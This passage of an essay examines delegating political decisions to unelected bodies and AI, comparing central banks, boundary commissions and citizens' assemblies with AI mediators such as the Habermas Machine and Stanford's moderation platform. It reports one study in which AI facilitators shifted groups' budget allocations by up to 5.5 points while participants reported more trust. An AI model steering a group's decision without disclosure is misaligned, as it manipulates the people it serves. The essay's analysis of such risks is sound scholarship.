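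He denies that this makes a country less democratic. In *Two-dimensional Democracy and the International Domain* (2002), he argues that democracy has a contestatory side as well as an electoral one, because citizens need a way to challenge what governments do between elections. Few people would call a country democratic if it held flawless elections but had no viable opposition and no independent courts. An independent body can leave citizens with at least as much power to challenge government decisions as a parliamentary majority would. His *Dispersing Power within the State* also rejects the objection that dividing power among several bodies undermines people's democratic control of the state.

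Pettit and Habermas disagree less than their vocabulary suggests. Habermas complains that public reasons have dropped out of politics, and Pettit would move certain decisions away from politicians so that public reasons count for more. Pettit's argument also gives some support to using AI as an arbiter, because an AI doesn't have to win elections. But the argument supports only bodies that citizens can effectively challenge, so an arbiter whose reasoning nobody could follow would fail his test, however honest it was.

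The political scientist Giandomenico Majone, who wrote mainly about European regulators in the 1990s, offers a different defence, that delegation helps governments keep their promises. Suppose a government promises to keep inflation at 2%, and unions and employers agree pay rises on that basis. Just before an election, the government has a reason to cut interest rates, because this brings a short boom and inflation rises, say to 5%, only later. In the next pay round, unions and employers expect 5% and agree pay rises to match, so the country has the higher inflation without the boom. Ministers would do better if they could bind themselves in advance. They can do so by giving control of interest rates to a central bank, and in Majone's view the bank's independence is the whole point of the arrangement.

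Majone also limits what may be delegated. He thinks unelected bodies may pursue goals that benefit nearly everybody, such as stable prices or safe medicines, but that elected majorities should decide whether to take from some people and give to others. The political scientists Andreas Follesdal and Simon Hix replied in 2006 that hardly any policy is purely one kind or the other. A rise in interest rates, for example, hurts people with mortgages and helps people with savings. Their objection counts against many existing regulators, but it doesn't help the case for an AI arbiter. A minimum wage moves money between workers, employers and customers, so under Majone's theory elected politicians should decide on it.

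### Conditions for delegating to a machine

Together, these arguments suggest five conditions for acceptable delegation: elected bodies set the mandate, the goal is limited, the unelected body gives public reasons, others can review its work, and elected bodies can take the power back. The Bank of England meets all five reasonably well. An Act of Parliament gives it the job of keeping prices stable, and the Treasury sets the inflation target at 2%. A nine-member committee votes on interest rates, and the Bank publishes how each member voted. If inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point, the governor has to explain why in an open letter. MPs can also question the committee in public. The Treasury can take back control temporarily in an emergency, and Parliament can repeal the Act.

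Parliament could give an AI system a mandate in much the same way, by naming it in a statute, but it would be hard to know what the statute had empowered. The Bank's staff change slowly, whereas a company can replace a model overnight with another of the same name. In the minimum-wage example, an update that raised the system's implicit weight on lost pay from 1.4 to 1.5 would reverse the policy without any change in the law. Caputo proposes that American agencies should have to give notice and explain themselves when a new version significantly changes the outcomes, the reasoning or the effect on particular groups. He compares such a change to amending the rule that the system applies. That seems right, though the proposal depends on someone testing each version on the same cases and noticing the change.

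A limited goal is harder to set. The Bank's target is a number that outsiders can check every month, whereas political questions are contested because people cannot agree on such a number. An elected council could set one by asking for the highest minimum wage forecast to eliminate no more than 3% of low-paid jobs, but, as with Sætra's box, the council would have made the divisive choice itself. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank, argues in *Unelected Power* (2018) that independent agencies should not make big choices about values or how to distribute wealth. By this standard, the central bank is a precedent for delegating the decisions that remain after the political dispute is settled.

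Boundary commissions, which draw the map of parliamentary constituencies, offer a more promising comparison. Since 2020, British ministers have had to carry out the commissions' recommendations without a vote in Parliament, after politicians had delayed one review and never acted on another. With a few exceptions, such as islands, each constituency must have an electorate within 5% of the average. Software could find a great many maps that satisfy this rule, and it wouldn't serve any party's interests unless somebody programmed it to. But choosing among those maps depends partly on values, for instance whether to keep a market town whole or join each half to the villages whose residents shop there. The commissions consult the public on these questions, and they could still do so if software drew the candidate maps.

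Constitutional courts are the hardest case for anyone who would delegate decisions only when the goal is limited, because they rule on abortion or free speech from a few vague phrases. A defender of AI can ask why nine judges may do this but a better-informed machine may not. Some democrats answer that the judges should not do it either. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argues that when reasonable citizens disagree about rights, a majority vote among judges has no better claim to settle the matter than a majority vote in parliament. People who accept such courts usually point out that judges hear arguments from both sides and must answer them in writing, and that dissenting judges explain what they think the majority got wrong.

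An LLM can write an opinion and a dissent in seconds. Whether these count as public reasons depends on whether they influenced the result. A dissenting judge has voted against the result and may persuade her successors. By contrast, nine runs of one model all sample the same source, and even nine different models may share much of their training data and many of their blind spots. Caputo proposes instead to rely less on a system's explanations of its own decisions. Agencies would keep a file on each system's purpose, data, test results, failures and changes, and courts would trust the technical side of a decision if independent auditors had checked it. An audit could confirm that a system always gives lost pay the same weight, but not that the weight is fair.

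AI has an advantage over human officials when decisions are reviewed. As Caputo says, an appeal that corrects one biased official does little about thousands of others, while a court that orders a correction to a shared system improves every later case. But an error in a shared system also affects every case until somebody finds it. Reviewers also need their own expertise, because an auditor who relied on the same model as the agency might well miss the same errors.

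Elected bodies can always write a power to revoke the delegation into law, but they may not be able to use it. An agency that has dismissed its economists cannot easily go back to setting rates without the system, and Caputo warns that companies could gain leverage over agencies that depend on their systems. Delegation to an AI may also be less credible. Majone argues that delegation makes a promise believable because ministers cannot quietly undo it. If a minister puts pressure on a central banker, the banker can refuse, complain to Parliament or resign in public, and the minister suffers politically. An operator can rewrite a system prompt in an afternoon, and the system may follow the new instructions without anyone outside knowing. Citizens could therefore struggle to remove an AI arbiter that its operator can easily change. Legislators could reduce both dangers by publishing the instructions,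 requiring a vote to alter them, and keeping enough staff to do the work without the system.

Agencies run by people are not secure from political interference either. In June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the US Supreme Court overruled a 1935 precedent that had let Congress protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the president. Dismissed commissioners can still tell the press why they lost their jobs. Caputo reads the ruling as an attempt to make clear who is responsible for what agencies do, while giving up some of their expertise.

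The comparison with existing institutions therefore supports using AI for some tasks, such as proposing constituency maps or forecasting inflation, where elected bodies have settled the goal and people can check the work. It gives very little support for letting an AI system decide how much weight to give job losses.

### Keeping LLMs out of formal decisions

In *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (2025), the philosophers Seth Lazar and Lorenzo Manuali review projects from the year or so after GPT-4's release in 2023. They find LLMs in four roles: summarising what people say, combining many opinions into a few statements, standing in for citizens by predicting their preferences, and running discussions. They conclude that LLMs should be kept well away from formal democratic decisions. Some parts of democracy, they argue, are valuable in themselves, and automating them loses that value even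 if the output is good. Other parts are fair and transparent procedures that people need because they disagree deeply and have unequal power, and predicting what everyone wants cannot replace those procedures. But Lazar and Manuali think LLMs could strengthen the informal public sphere, where people look for information, form groups and hold their leaders to account.

Under this division, an LLM could explain the government's minimum wage plans to a café owner, or help a group of cleaners check a minister's figures and write to their MP, but it could not vote for the cleaners or set the rate. The division is attractive because citizens keep their power to contest decisions and may get better at using it. It is also stricter than Caputo's, since he would let AI help decide benefit claims.

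But chatbots can also do harm in the informal sphere. If most voters get their explanations from two or three companies' chatbots, a slant in those chatbots will reach Parliament through the voters. Caputo sees a similar danger when agencies use chatbots to explain their own proposals, because an agency could stress the benefits and play down the drawbacks without saying anything false. He proposes that agencies present credible alternatives with the best arguments for them, and that an independent body check samples of the chatbots' output.

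Public consultations test the line more severely because they bring informal opinion into formal government. Suppose ministers consult on a higher minimum wage and receive 10,000 responses. 8,000 are copies of one campaign letter, and 1,950 are individual letters about prices and working hours. The other 50 come from care homes that cannot raise their fees and say they would have to close beds. Officials ask an LLM for every theme that appears in at least 1% of responses. The care homes make up only 0.5%, so the summary leaves out their objection. The minister reads the summary, which is accurate, and approves the rise. A human made the decision and no system recommended anything, but whoever chose the 1% threshold kept the minister from seeing the most serious objection.

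A ban on AI summaries would not guarantee that anyone read the 50 letters. The US Environmental Protection Agency had to process 700,000 comments when it revised its standard for fine-particle pollution. Caputo says that agencies facing such numbers give priority to well-resourced groups whose objections could turn into lawsuits. Care homes with no lawyers might therefore do better if an LLM summarised the letters. Lazar and Manuali themselves accept that civil servants' summaries probably lose information and add bias.

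It matters more whether officials can recover what the summary left out. One easy check is to read a random sample. An official who reads 300 of the 10,000 responses has about a 78% chance of seeing at least one letter from a care home. If the software first sets aside the 8,000 identical letters and the official reads 300 of the remaining 2,000, the chance rises above 99.9%. The official still has to recognise that the letter matters, which is a reason to give the job to someone who knows about care homes. Respondents could also see how the system had classified their letters and object, much as the parties to the American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrations check the AI's summary of their case. An official who skips these checks and works only from the summary has given an LLM a part in the formal decision, regardless of who has to sign it.

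## The case for citizens' deliberation, and its record without AI

Deliberative democrats agree with critics of an AI arbiter that citizens should decide contested questions themselves, but they think elections and opinion polls are poor ways to do so. They want people who disagree to hear the evidence and argue the question together, with AI as an aid at most. Organisers have tried this many times without AI, mainly in two forms. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens fills in a questionnaire, spends a few days discussing the issues, and fills it in again. In a citizens' assembly, a group chosen by lot meets over several weeks or months and votes on joint recommendations.

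### What discussion adds to a poll

People sometimes give pollsters opinions on subjects they have never thought about. When George Bishop and colleagues asked Cincinnati residents in 1978 about the "1975 Public Affairs Act", about a third gave an opinion, although no such law existed. James Fishkin, the Stanford political scientist who invented the deliberative poll, explains such answers much as Brennan explains ignorant voters. People have little reason to learn about an issue when their opinion is one among millions. Fishkin is more hopeful than Brennan because he thinks this changes in a group of about a dozen, where each person's opinion matters and others are likely to ask for reasons.

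Deliberative democrats value discussion not only because it informs citizens but also because they believe people owe one another reasons for the laws they impose. In a well-known version of this idea from 1989, the philosopher Joshua Cohen argued that a decision is legitimate only if free and equal citizens could have agreed to it after reasoning together. If discussion offered only better information, an AI system that predicted what informed citizens would think might do as well.

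In the minimum-wage example, the neighbour who gives lost pay double weight might lose a poll by 49% to 51% and learn only that he was outnumbered. In a discussion, supporters of the rise would have to explain to him why it justifies losing 50 jobs. He might persuade them to phase the rise in or to pay for retraining. If he still lost, they would at least have answered his objection, which may make him more willing to accept the result as fair (losers' consent).

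However, not everyone gets an equal hearing in a discussion. In *Against Deliberation* (1997), the political scientist Lynn Sanders pointed out that men and people of higher status tend to talk more and take the lead on American juries. Discussion also leaves some disagreements about values unresolved, and Cohen accepts that people must then vote.

### America in One Room

Discussion could even drive people further apart. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in his "law of group polarisation" that discussion tends to move a group further in the direction it already leans, because its members mostly hear arguments for their own side and want to fit in. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) tested whether carefully designed discussion could prevent this.

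America in One Room brought 526 registered voters from across the United States to Dallas for a long weekend in September 2019. A control group of 844 answered essentially the same questions but received no briefing and held no organised discussions. The participants read arguments for and against 47 policy proposals. Experts with opposing views had checked these arguments. The participants talked in groups of about 13, led by moderators trained to hide their own opinions, and put questions to panels of experts who disagreed with each other. At the end, each participant privately rated every proposal from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). There was no group vote, so nobody had to reveal a final position to the others.

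Republicans and Democrats had started far apart on 26 of the proposals, and their average ratings moved closer on 22 of these. On 20, they came significantly closer than in the control group or ended up on the same side. On a scale from 0 to 100, Democrats' warmth towards Republicans also rose from about 19 to 33, and Republicans' warmth towards Democrats rose from about 20 to 35.

One of the 26 proposals was to raise the federal minimum wage from $7.25 to $15 an hour. Over the weekend, Democratic support fell from 82% to 59%, and Republican opposition rose from 63% to 71%. Both parties moved against the increase, but Democrats moved further, so the gap between the parties' average ratings shrank from 5.05 points to 3.77. That is still a wide disagreement on a ten-point scale. Some participants worried that a single national rate ignored local differences, a partly factual concern that regional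 rates might address.

Most of the change in policy views was gone ten months later. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) combined each person's ratings of the 26 proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). On immigration, the participants' average fell from 4.34 to 3.17 over the weekend, then rose to 4.01 by July 2020. On the economy, it rose from 4.26 to 4.79, then fell to 4.34. The long-term effects on policy views appeared to vanish when participants were compared with the control group, and the warmer feelings faded too.

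Fishkin and colleagues reply that it matters little for public consultation if participants later change their minds, because the aim is to learn what people think while the arguments are fresh. A jury's verdict also stands after the jurors have forgotten the evidence. But nobody asks jurors to speak for the public, and it is awkward to tell other citizens that they would hold a view on reflection when the participants themselves no longer hold it.

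The researchers did find a large difference in voting intentions a year later. Participants favoured Joe Biden over Donald Trump by 59.5% to 31.3%, compared with 44.6% to 40.8% in the control group. Fishkin and colleagues believe the weekend awakened people's interest in politics, and participants did follow the campaign more closely. But the control group was somewhat more conservative to begin with, and its share of people with no education beyond high school was 11 percentage points higher. The researchers adjusted for such differences, but the strongest causal path they could measure was through changes in policy views, and it raised the chance of a Biden vote by only about two percentage points. That leaves most of the 15-point difference in his support unexplained.

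America in One Room produced no binding decision. Politicians could use the results or ignore them.

### Three assemblies and who had the last word

Ireland's assembly took on abortion, a question that politicians had avoided for years. The Eighth Amendment to the constitution had in effect banned abortion since 1983, and only a referendum could remove the amendment. *When mini-publics and maxi-publics coincide* (Farrell, Suiter and colleagues, 2020) describes how recruiters went door to door to find 99 members who matched the population by sex, age, social class and region. Over five weekends between November 2016 and April 2017, the members heard from experts, campaigners and people with personal experience, and talked in small groups with trained moderators.

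They then voted in secret. More than 87% opposed keeping the amendment in full, according to Highland Radio's *Citizens Assembly vote to recommend a referendum on the Eighth Amendment* (2017). A smaller majority, 51 to 38, wanted to replace it with a clause authorising parliament to legislate, according to The Irish Times' *Assembly votes to mandate Oireachtas to legislate for abortion*. The members recommended allowing abortion for any reason up to 12 weeks, for specified reasons up to 22 weeks, and in a few cases without a time limit, according to the simplified summary in I-CONnect's *Considering the First Phase of Ireland's Citizen Assembly*.

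These votes were advisory. A parliamentary committee preferred to delete the amendment without replacing it, but the final bill followed the assembly, according to the Electoral Reform Society's *The Irish abortion referendum*. Voters made the binding decision on the constitution, approving the change in May 2018 by 66% to 34%. Parliament then passed a law that allowed abortion on request up to 12 weeks and set tighter limits after that than the assembly had wanted.

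Some commentators complained early on that the assembly did not represent the public, according to Involve's *Citizens' Assembly behind Irish abortion referendum*. They had a point, because when the organisers first let researchers ask members about abortion, on the third weekend, only 9% wanted to keep the existing constitutional position, against 23% in a national survey. Supporters of change made up 62% of both groups, so the assembly had too few opponents and too many undecided members. Most of the members who later moved towards reform had been undecided. Farrell and colleagues could not tell whether the arguments or the majority around them had persuaded these members. They suggest that future recruiters also balance members' opinions on the issue.

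The assembly may have done more to move politicians than voters. A clear majority of the public already favoured repeal while it was meeting, and the final result was only a few points higher. *The Death of Conservative Ireland?* (Elkink, Farrell and colleagues, 2019) analyses an exit poll of 3,779 voters, about a third of whom answered questions on the assembly. Each extra correct answer to three factual questions about it was associated with roughly 40% higher odds of voting Yes, after adjusting for religion, party and attitudes to abortion. This is a correlation, and age and churchgoing were much more strongly associated with the vote. The assembly gave politicians a worked-out proposal and some evidence that ordinary people could discuss abortion calmly. Flinders and Buller might see this as a government handing off a painful issue, but the issue then went to a public campaign and a vote.

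British Columbia's assembly proposed a reform that had an even clearer majority behind it and still failed. In 2004 about 160 citizens spent most of a year studying electoral systems. By 146 votes to 7, they recommended the single transferable vote, in which voters rank the candidates and each district elects several members. The provincial government had promised a referendum on the result, but required 60% of the vote and majorities in 60% of districts. In May 2005 the proposal won majorities in 77 of the 79 districts but only 57.7% of the vote. In a second referendum four years later it won 39%. Voters made the binding decision, but politicians who owed their seats to the existing system had set the threshold. That threshold let 42% of voters block the change in 2005, though there are respectable reasons for making constitutional change difficult.

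In France, the president and parliament made the final decisions. After the "yellow vest" protests against a rise in fuel tax, President Emmanuel Macron convened 150 citizens chosen by lot to find socially just ways to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030. He promised to send their proposals "without filter" to parliament or a referendum, or to put them directly into regulations. In June 2020 they gave him 149 proposals. He rejected three almost at once, including a lower motorway speed limit and a tax on dividends, and ministers and parliament weakened many others. For example, the members wanted to end domestic flights where a train could make the journey in under four hours, but the climate law of 2021 set the limit at two and a half hours. A planned referendum on adding environmental protection to the constitution never took place because the two chambers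 of parliament could not agree on the wording.

When the members reconvened to judge the government's response, they gave it an average mark of 3.3 out of 10. Macron and parliament were entitled to reject proposals, since they had been elected and the 150 members had not. But Macron's promise had led the members to expect more than an advisory role.

### Fishkin's trilemma and how AI might ease it

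An Irish voter's chance of a seat in the abortion assembly was about one in 34,000. Fishkin thinks deliberation stays small because democracies find it hard to achieve political equality, mass participation and real deliberation together, a problem he calls a trilemma. A referendum counts every vote equally and lets everyone take part, but many people vote without weighing the arguments. An online forum can offer open participation and some serious discussion, but organised groups and confident writers dominate it. A deliberative poll gives everyone an equal chance of selection and gives those selected time to think, but it leaves out almost everybody else.

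Deliberation is hard to extend to a whole electorate. If all 3.4 million Irish voters met in one place and each spoke for a minute, the meeting would last more than six years. Dividing them into groups of 13, as in Dallas, would require about 260,000 groups, each with its own moderator.

Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, has long argued that groups solve problems better when their members think in different ways, so excluding most citizens wastes what they know. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Bring Deliberation to the Masses?* she gives a qualified yes and describes two possible designs. One is a huge online discussion in which algorithms help sort people into small groups and carry arguments between them. The other is a large number of assemblies whose members are chosen by lot and rotate so that many more citizens get a turn. AI would help run and connect these assemblies.

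An online version of America in One Room brought together more than 900 people in 2021 to discuss climate and energy, and their opinions converged in a similar way, according to NORC's *America in One Room*. Stanford's automated platform has handled up to 1,000 people in 104 groups, and Fishkin and colleagues see no theoretical limit on the number. These events relied on random samples, so they show that organisers can run more groups at once, but not that a whole electorate would take part.

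In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) examine all three parts of the trilemma. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, and several helped build their example system, the Habermas Machine, which drafts group statements from people's written opinions. They argue that an AI mediator could support equality by combining people's preferences under an explicit rule that outsiders can inspect, provided it predicts everyone's preferences equally well. It could improve deliberation by answering factual questions and by helping less articulate people put their views into words, which would partly answer Sanders's complaint.

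For mass participation, they suggest working in layers. A thousand residents would sit at 100 virtual tables of ten, and the system would draft a statement of common ground for each table. It would then group the tables into ten clusters of ten and look for agreement within each cluster, then across the clusters. Residents could inspect the statements at every level, which is easier than checking a single summary of 1,000 opinions.

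Layers could also filter out minority views. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 residents share an objection and the organisers seat everyone at random. At about 74 of the 100 tables, either nobody holds the objection or only one person does. If the system treats a lone objector as outside the common ground, most tables will leave the objection out of their reports. The designers could reduce this risk by having each table report its disagreements too, an option that Tessler and colleagues mention in another context.

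People who use the Habermas Machine write to the mediator and do not talk to each other. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that this may sacrifice trust and empathy, though it also spares people some social pressure. The participants in Dallas spent a weekend face to face, so their warmer feelings are weak evidence that exchanging written opinions would have the same effect. Experiments with the system used groups of no more than five, and its designers do not know whether people would take part in good faith if the political stakes were real. They intend its statements only as proposals, so it is a mediator and not an arbiter.

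### Lafont's objection to binding assemblies

In *Open Democracy* (2020), Landemore argues that assemblies chosen by lot could make laws, not just give advice. She thinks their members can represent their fellow citizens democratically because everyone had the same chance of selection. Cristina Lafont, who, like Landemore, rejects rule by the knowledgeable, objects in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) that this would require "blind deference" from everyone else. An assembly may resemble the public when it first meets, but its members then study the question for weeks to improve their opinions. If their opinions change, they no longer mirror the public's, and other citizens would have to obey conclusions they had no part in reaching. If the assembly still agrees with the public, Lafont thinks it may be unnecessary.

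When a Democrat who stayed at home and supports a $15 minimum wage hears that many Democrats in Dallas changed their minds, she has a good reason to look at their arguments, but no duty to adopt their conclusion. They may have learned something about rural employers that would persuade her too. Or they may have cared more than she does about leaving such decisions to the states, in which case their change of mind gives her little reason to change hers.

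Defenders of binding assemblies can answer that people already obey parliaments whose debates they have not followed and whose members they voted against. This weakens Lafont's charge, because nobody can personally examine every law. But voters cannot remove an assembly that has already disbanded, as they can a government they dislike.

The more common reply is that assemblies should advise and that voters or parliaments should decide. Lafont does not object to assemblies that prompt a wider public debate, and Ireland's is a good example. Farrell and colleagues reject the idea that the Irish assembly was unnecessary, because although polls had favoured reform, observers did not expect such liberal recommendations or an easy referendum.

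Advice can still have considerable power. In British Columbia, the assembly chose the only reform on the ballot, so voters who wanted a different one could not vote for it. Fred Cutler, Richard Johnston and colleagues surveyed voters there and found that some who knew little about the proposed system backed it because they trusted the assembly. This is a kind of deference, though milder than the kind Lafont fears, because voters could withhold it and many did.

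Mass deliberation with AI might answer Lafont's objection more directly, because fewer people would have to defer to an assembly they had never joined. But in the scheme with 100 tables, each resident would hear the arguments at only one. Residents could read the statements from the other 99 tables, but they would have to trust that those statements, and the final text the system made from them, were faithful to what people had said.

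## How AI mediators work and what the experiments found

The best-known AI mediator is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, which tries to write statements that every member of a discussion group can endorse. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, published by Tessler, Bakker and colleagues in *Science* in October 2024, describes the system and its tests on 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. Other researchers have since given AI different jobs, such as timing the speakers on a video call or deliberating in place of people who are absent.

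### How the Habermas Machine writes a statement

A group of about five people spends roughly 15 minutes on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

1. Each member privately writes a paragraph of 10 to 200 words, giving an opinion and usually the reasons for it.
2. A language model reads all the paragraphs and writes 16 candidate statements.
3. A smaller model predicts how each member would rank the 16, going by that member's paragraph.
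4. A voting rule called the Schulze method combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The system repeats the process to produce several statements.
5. The members rank these statements themselves, and the same rule picks the group's initial statement.
6. Each member privately writes a critique of it. The system uses the critiques to write new candidates and holds another simulated election.
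7. The members rank the revised statements, then choose between the best of them and the initial one.

The predicting model gives each statement a score for each member. If one statement scores *a* and another scores *b*, the model puts the chance that the member prefers the statement scoring *a* at

1 / (1 + *e*ᵇ⁻ᵃ).

Equal scores mean that a person is equally likely to prefer either statement, and a one-point lead means a chance of about 73% that they prefer the higher-scoring one. The researchers trained the model on earlier participants' rankings so that its scores fitted their choices.

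The Schulze method compares the statements in pairs. Suppose five people discuss the minimum wage and the candidate statements are three: raise it now, phase the rise in, or leave it alone. Two members prefer them in that order and two in the reverse order. The fifth prefers phasing in, then raising it now, then leaving it alone. Phasing in beats each of the others by three votes to two, so it wins, although only one member ranked it first. With 16 candidates there are 120 such comparisons, and sometimes no statement beats all the others. The method then also counts indirect wins, where one statement beats another that beats a third, and rates each chain by its narrowest victory. Near-copies do not split the vote, so a position is not at a disadvantage if the model writes five versions of it.

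In a later paper, Tessler and colleagues report that the simulated election increased people's endorsement more than any other part of the system. The small model trained to predict rankings also worked better than a much larger general-purpose one. But *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that the system infers people's preferences at this stage instead of asking for them. Members rank only the four statements selected this way. If the model predicts a member's preferences wrongly, she may never see the statement she would have liked best. Tessler and colleagues warn that this could happen more often to people who write in non-standard English. They suggest letting members see and correct the predictions.

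### Comparison with human mediators

To compare the system with people, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly picked one member of each to be the mediator. The mediators received some training in writing group statements, and a bonus whenever the group preferred theirs. In each round, the other members read one statement from the mediator and one from the Habermas Machine. They preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time. The AI wrote longer statements (126 words on average against 105), but members still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length.

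A separate panel of 155 raters found the AI's statements clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view. The panel saw no significant difference in how fairly the statements summarised the opinions or how well they included the minority.

This is a modest win over amateur mediators. A professional would question people and redraft, but this experiment left out the critique round. The AI's practical advantage is speed, since it took seconds and the human mediators took several minutes.

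Participants' critiques improved the AI's statements. In three other sets of groups, with 1,692 participants, people chose the revised statement over the initial one 64% to 68% of the time. They might have preferred it because they had worked on it, so the researchers ran a further test with 245 people. Everyone wrote critiques, but some of the new statements came from a version of the system that had not received them. Groups ranked the statements that drew on their critiques above those that did not.

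### Changes in participants' opinions

Participants also rated a position such as "taxes are too high" before and after the discussions. The researchers measured a group's agreement as the difference between the percentages of members on each side. A group of five that splits four to one scores 80 − 20 = 60, and a unanimous group scores 100.

Average agreement rose by about eight points. In a group of five, one person crossing from the minority to the majority adds 40 points, so one such switch in every five groups, with nobody else moving, would produce an eight-point rise. In one of the three sets of groups, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Participants reported no change of view after 60.3% of rounds and a move towards the group's opinion after 30.1%, which also suggests a limited effect.

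When the researchers had 372 people read and rate one another's opinions without a mediator, agreement within the groups did not change on average. With a mediator, opinions converged in a similar way even in rounds where the group preferred the human mediator's statement to the AI's. Reading an attempt at common ground may therefore matter more than who or what wrote it. This is uncertain, because those groups had also read an AI statement, and the researchers made the comparison only as an exploratory analysis.

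### The weight of minority opinions

A mediator could raise agreement just by siding with the majority. To check for this, the researchers used software that turns a text into numbers representing its meaning. For each question they drew a line from "disagree" to "agree" and found where every opinion and every group statement fell on it. They then treated the statement's position as a weighted average:

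statement = (1 − *w*) × majority opinion + *w* × minority opinion.

If the majority's opinions sit at 10 on the line and the minority's at 0, a statement at 7.1 gives the minority a weight of 0.29.

People in the minority made up 29% of their groups on average, and the initial statements gave their opinions a matching weight of 0.29. The weight rose to 0.36 in the revised statements. The researchers think that the initial statements appealed to the majority and drew objections from the minority, and that the revisions then incorporated those objections. People's own views more often moved toward the majority, which grew in 29% to 32% of the rounds that began with a disagreement, while the minority grew in 20% to 26%.

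The measure is rough, since a paragraph's place on the line accounted for only about 41% of the variation in how its writers had rated the question. A statement can also fall between two camps because it presents both their cases or because it is too vague to offend either.

### A virtual citizens' assembly

Most participants came from an online recruitment platform. For a more realistic test, the researchers also recruited 200 people who matched the UK population by age, gender, ethnicity, class and region, working with the Sortition Foundation, which recruits members for citizens' assemblies. These participants met online for an hour a week over three weeks in spring 2023, and every group discussed the same nine questions. Opinion shifted in the same direction across groups on five of the questions.

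| Position | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

The evidence was strong for asylum and prisons and weaker for the other three issues. Views on Brexit did not change. Opposition to free childcare from birth rose from 33% to 41%, but the increase could have been due to chance.

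In Dallas, opinion on a higher minimum wage had moved the other way. The countries and proposals were different, so the results do not contradict each other. The Dallas participants also had briefing papers and experts, whereas the British groups had only their own opinions and the AI's statements. The conclusions people reach in a discussion probably depend a good deal on the information organisers give them.

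The researchers found no sign that statements favoring one side had moved people toward that side. This is somewhat reassuring, but the finding relies on the same rough measure of a statement's position.

### Limits of the 2024 experiments

Participants never spoke to each other. They also had no fact-checkers or experts to consult, so a group that started with a false belief about asylum seekers could have based its agreement on that belief. A language model drafted the questions, and the researchers removed those likely to provoke offensive remarks, a screening step that real disputes don't go through.

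No real decision depended on the groups' statements. A café owner who knew that her group's statement would set the minimum wage would have a reason to exaggerate her opposition, and the experiments don't show how the system would cope if everyone did this. The researchers also measured opinions straight after each session, and the shifts they found may not have lasted, since the Dallas participants' views mostly drifted back.

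### AI facilitators in live discussions

In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, another Google DeepMind team (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) tested AI in live conversation. They put 879 people into groups of three to divide a budget among charities. Each person proposed a split before and after a five-minute group text chat. The researchers paid out $7,200 according to the final proposals, giving more weight to groups that agreed more closely.

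One experiment compared three companies' models as facilitators. The other compared two styles of AI facilitation against having no facilitator. In one style, the AI mainly summarised. In the other, it worked from a list of common failures, such as drifting off topic or agreeing too soon, and stepped in when it detected one.

Facilitation did not significantly increase agreement, but participants preferred having it. Their most common reason was that it included everyone, although neither the transcripts nor the surveys showed more equal participation. An exploratory analysis found that the AI also shifted the share that some charities received by up to 5.5 percentage points. This is concerning because participants reported more trust in the process under the same conditions in which the AI influenced the result.

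The experiment's design differed from that of the 2024 work. Its facilitators were general-purpose models with instructions, and they joined a conversation instead of drafting a statement for people to criticise. Every group, with or without AI, also had a financial reason to agree, which may have left a facilitator little to add. Still, the results are a reason not to judge a mediator by how much people like it.

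### Stanford's automated moderator

*Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) describes Stanford University's online platform, which is designed to copy the restrained moderators of a deliberative poll. People talk by video in groups of about 8 to 15. The software runs a queue of speakers, cuts off long speeches, privately encourages quiet members to speak and flags abuse. It also displays arguments for and against each proposal, which the organisers have vetted in advance, and asks the group to vote on when to move on. It does not correct false statements, summarise the discussion or look for consensus.

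Even so, the platform is not quite neutral about content. When it prompts a quiet member, it can suggest an argument the group has hardly discussed, so whoever wrote the list of arguments has some influence on the conversation.

Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy*, analysed the platform's 2021 trial, the online successor to America in One Room, which covered climate and energy. They compared 962 participants with a control group of 661 people who only answered the questionnaires. On 22 of the 27 most polarised questions, participants' views changed significantly more than the control group's. On many issues, Republican support for climate action rose from around 35% to 55% or more. Democrats became more supportive of new nuclear power stations.

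A year later, before the 2022 congressional elections, participants' voting intentions followed their concern about climate change more closely than the control group's did. Among people who called climate their most important issue, participants were about 10% more likely than the control group to want Democrats to control Congress. Among those who thought it unimportant, participants were 23% less likely. Fishkin and colleagues take this as a sign that deliberation helps people vote according to their policy views. However, people rated the importance of climate after the event, which may have changed their ratings, and this weakens the comparison.

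The climate trial also cannot separate the effect of the automated moderator from that of the briefing papers and expert panels that came with it. An experiment in Finland in November 2023 separated them by giving all participants the same materials and the chance to question experts. Herne and Grönlund describe in *Good Deliberation Regardless of Mode?* how they randomly assigned 671 people to meet in person with a human moderator, on Zoom with a human moderator, or on Stanford's platform without a human moderator. Opinions moved in the same direction in all three settings, by only slightly different amounts. Support for legalising cannabis rose and support for cutting fuel taxes fell, according to Lovio's *671 Finns took part in the Citizens’ Parliament*. Gelauff and colleagues report that the results of a further trial in Nepal, where participants had audio but no video, mostly agreed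 with the Finnish ones.

This is stronger evidence for automation than the Habermas Machine has, because the study used random assignment and a full deliberation with experts. But it supports a narrower claim, that software can do a moderator's routine work without changing participants' final views. That work did not require the software to put anyone's views into words.

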